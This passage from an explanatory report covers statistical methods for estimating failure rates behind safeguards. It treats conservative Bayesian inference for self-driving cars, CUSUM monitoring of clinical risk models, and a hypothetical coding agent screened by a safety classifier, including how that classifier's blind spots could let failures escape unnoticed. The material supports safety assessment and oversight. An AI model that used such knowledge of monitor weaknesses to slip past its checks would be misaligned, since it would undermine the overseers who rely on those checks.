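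An analyst can allow for missing protection with one more input. If a safeguard is working for a share a of the exposure and has a miss rate of m when it works, its effective miss rate is

a × m + (1 − a).

If the coding company's classifier is off for 1% of actions, its effective miss rate rises only from 17% to 17.8%. For a barrier that misses one attempt in 1,000, the same 1% raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 1.1%, an elevenfold increase. The fewer attempts a safeguard misses when it is on, the more its effective miss rate depends on how often it is off. A company can check directly whether a safeguard is on, for example by starting every test run with a harmless attempt to reach an outside address.

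### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before operation begins, developers usually have some reason to expect a low failure rate, such as earlier test results. Bayesian inference can combine that expectation with later evidence, but it normally requires a complete *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate. With few or no failures on record, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

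The method in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) requires much less from the analyst. The analyst states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and the lowest credible rate. Many priors fit this description, and *conservative Bayesian inference* uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence that the rate is below the claimed level p.

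For a record of n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. Acceptable cars are then only just good enough and unacceptable ones only just too dangerous, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart. The confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n],

and reaching 95% takes approximately

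n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

miles. In the paper's main example, human drivers have 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. A company aims to be 100 times safer, and wants to claim with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as people.

| Starting confidence that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| None stated (the calculation behind the rule of three) | 275 million |

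The confident company needs a quarter of the miles the standard calculation requires. But it was already 90% sure, and the 69 million miles add only five percentage points. A regulator who gave the goal a 50% chance of being met would ask for about 273 million miles. The method never supports a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however long the clean record is.

A single fatal event greatly increases the mileage required. For a stricter claim of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles, the confident company would need about 186 million miles without a fatal event, but 3.88 billion with one. Under the least favourable prior, a car that meets the goal now has the lowest credible rate, one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles, so a single fatal event is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. The analyst chooses this floor, and lowering it a thousandfold would add another 1.7 billion miles.

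These figures are for a car that drove without help. A safety driver makes a clean record less informative, just as a better classifier does. With a driver who prevents 90% of fatal crashes, the confident company needs 690 million miles instead of 69 million. After 69 million supervised miles, its confidence rises only from 90% to 90.7%. A conservative analysis therefore needs a lower limit on the driver's miss rate as well as a prior for the car.

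That limit may not hold from one software version to the next. Zhao and colleagues point out that better software probably makes drivers worse at taking over, because they trust the car more and pay less attention. Their 2020 paper extends the method to updates and new environments by adding a partial belief about how the rates before and after the change are related. In a simple form of this, the analyst adds up the doubts. If she is 95% confident that the old version meets a claim and 90% confident that the new version is no worse, her doubts of 5% and 10% add to 15%, so she can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the claim too.

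### When two estimates disagree

Suppose the coding company also replays the month's million actions with the classifier off and finds 120 failures, with a 95% range of 100 to 143. The labelled stops gave an estimate of 201, with a range of 145 to 280. If both methods measured the same thing correctly, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, reduces random error but does not remove bias, and at least one of the methods here is biased. The weighted average is 135 failures per million, with a range of 115 to 158. The true rate of 200 is far outside this range.

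The company should first check that both estimates use the same definition of harm, the same unit and the same set of running safeguards. It can then apply both methods to the same actions and examine the cases where they differ. Suppose it replays ten escaped failures that are known to have done harm, and only six do harm in the copy. The replay then detects about 60% of real failures, and correcting its estimate of 120 gives 120/0.6 = 200. With only ten cases, the true share could be from 31% to 83%, so the corrected estimate could lie between about 145 and 390. The replay estimate is now consistent with the one from the labels, but it is too uncertain to add much information.

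Agreement between the methods can also mislead. If the company had used the same copy to judge whether the 50 dangerous-looking stops would have done harm, it would have counted 24 as harmful instead of 40. Both methods would then have given about 120, which would have looked like confirmation.

Sometimes nobody can find out why two estimates disagree. The company should then publish both and check whether they lead to different decisions. For example, a company that would remove the classifier only if the unprotected rate were below 50 per million can act without resolving the disagreement if both estimates fall on the same side of that threshold.

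### What a fall in stopped events means

Suppose the classifier stops 3,700 actions the next month instead of 4,165, with the number of actions unchanged. The drop is too large to be chance, but most of it must come from fewer false alarms, because even an agent that never failed would have had about 4,000 stops at the earlier false-alarm rate. The drop therefore does not by itself show that the agent has become safer.

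| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The agent fails less often | On the same saved tasks, with the classifier off, the new agent fails less than the old one. A smaller share of stops are real failures, and random audits find no more escapes than before. |
| The classifier has become weaker | It stops fewer of last month's saved actions than it did at the time, and catches fewer planted failures. |
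| People use the agent differently | The mix of tasks has changed, but the stop rate for each kind of task has not. |
| Failures take a form the classifier does not recognise | It catches old test failures as well as before, but random audits, users or a different kind of detector find more escapes. |

A change in use could explain the whole fall. If the classifier stops 1.2% of database commands and 0.22% of everything else, and database commands fall from 20% to 15% of the total, the rate of stops falls from 4,160 to 3,670 per million.

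The last cause is the hardest to detect because the count of stops and the usual test of the classifier can both look normal. Only evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier can reveal it, which is a reason to keep auditing a random sample of allowed actions even when the audits rarely find anything.

Extrapolating a long trend doesn't solve the problem. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues fitted eight forecasting models to 528 takeovers from 51 months of Waymo's road tests, and corrected each model for its past errors. Most of the corrected models predicted roughly the same distance to the next takeover. But even a model with an excellent record can be wrong after the latest update. If the update makes the software much more dangerous, the forecast won't change until the next failure.

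### Monitoring a system whose alarms change the outcome

A hospital that uses a risk model wants to know promptly when its predictions become unreliable. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* proposes comparing each untreated patient's outcome with that patient's predicted risk. The average outcome of untreated patients is a poor guide because it shifts whenever doctors change whom they treat.

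The method is a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. Let yᵢ be 1 if untreated patient i has the bad outcome and 0 if not, and let rᵢ be the predicted risk. In its simplest form, the monitor calculates

C(t) = max over s of |(yₛ − rₛ) + … + (y_t − r_t)|,

which is the largest total error over any run of patients up to the present. While the predictions are right, positive and negative errors tend to cancel. If every patient has a predicted risk of 10% and the true risk rises to 15%, the sum grows by one for every 20 patients. After 400 patients it is about 20, when chance alone would typically produce about 6. The full version also weights the errors by the patients' characteristics, so that opposite changes in different groups do not cancel.

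To set its alarm limit, the monitor simulates many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed. It then chooses the limit so that only a set share of the sequences, such as 10%, ever cross it.

Using only untreated patients is valid if treated and untreated patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics would have the same risk without treatment, or if their risks would differ but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% have an actual risk of 15%, because doctors recognise and treat the sicker ones. If their risk later rises to 20%, the increase is still visible. It could be hidden if doctors became better at recognising sick patients at the same time. In a simulation of that worst case, the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%.

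Other simulations tested how the monitor interacts with retraining and with doctors' trust. When the relationship between patients' characteristics and their risk changed a lot, retraining the model delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. When it changed less, retraining often repaired the model before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm, so fewer than half of the runs raised one.

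Doctors' trust in the predictions caused more trouble. When they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the change mainly affected the patients at highest risk, detection took much longer because few of those patients went untreated. Feng and colleagues later compared several monitors and found that one that didn't account for treatment was sometimes the fastest and sometimes among the slowest. Among those that did, the most sensitive checked for overconfident predictions in any group of patients instead of tracking average accuracy.

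The researchers also tried the CUSUM on past records of nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained a model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019, counted anyone who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated, and began monitoring in December 2019 with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, and its chart suggested that the change had begun in May. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and Covid-19 may have affected patients' health, but the monitor could not distinguish between these possible causes.

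Monitoring raised no alarm for a second version of the model, which was retrained after every ten patients. But monitoring of that version began only in October 2020, months after the suspected change, so the lack of an alarm is weaker evidence for retraining than it appears.

The coding company's classifier stops every action that scores above a threshold, much as the doctors treat every patient above one. A CUSUM on allowed actions could detect new failures among low-scoring actions, but not among those the classifier always stops. To detect those, the company can release a random sample of the actions it would otherwise stop into an isolated copy. At a 5% release rate, it sees an average of 8.3 failures a month. If it investigates whenever it sees 15 or more in a month, it will investigate in about 2% of months when the failure rate hasn't changed, and it has roughly a two-thirds chance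 of noticing a doubled rate in the first month.

### A reporting checklist

A reader who sees only "201 failures per million" can't tell what the figure covers or when it will go out of date. The right-hand column shows the checklist entries for the company's hypothetical month.

| What to report | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Decision and rate | Whether to run the agent without its classifier; this needs the unprotected rate |
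| Failure and unit | An action that would delete files a user needs or send a password outside; per million actions |
| Conditions | Current agent, instructions and mix of tasks; sandbox and user review on; classifier off |
| Exposure | 1,000,000 actions in 20,000 tasks over one month |
| Raw counts | 4,165 stops; 8 reported incidents |
| Evidence on stops | 1,000 chosen at random; 50 looked dangerous; reviewers judged that 40 would have done harm |
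| Evidence on misses | Classifier caught 43 of 52 known failures, none of them a failure that everyone overlooked |
| Unprotected rate | 201 per million (95% range 145–280) |
| Residual rate | 34 per million (16–75) with the classifier on |
| Largest source of uncertainty | Labels on stops for the unprotected rate; the catch rate for the residual rate |
| Dependence | A proposed second safeguard caught 10 of 20 failures that the classifier missed; forecast 17 escapes (7–42), not the 3.4 that independence predicts |
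| Disagreement | Full replay found 120 per million; about 200 after correction for harm the copy does not reproduce (145–390) |
| Protection checked | Planted test actions confirmed that the classifier was running in every region, every day |
| Not covered | Deliberate attacks; kinds of failure missing from the test set; changes in users' behaviour after an announcement |
| Expiry | Three months, or sooner if the agent, classifier or mix of tasks changes, or if 15 or more released actions fail in a month |
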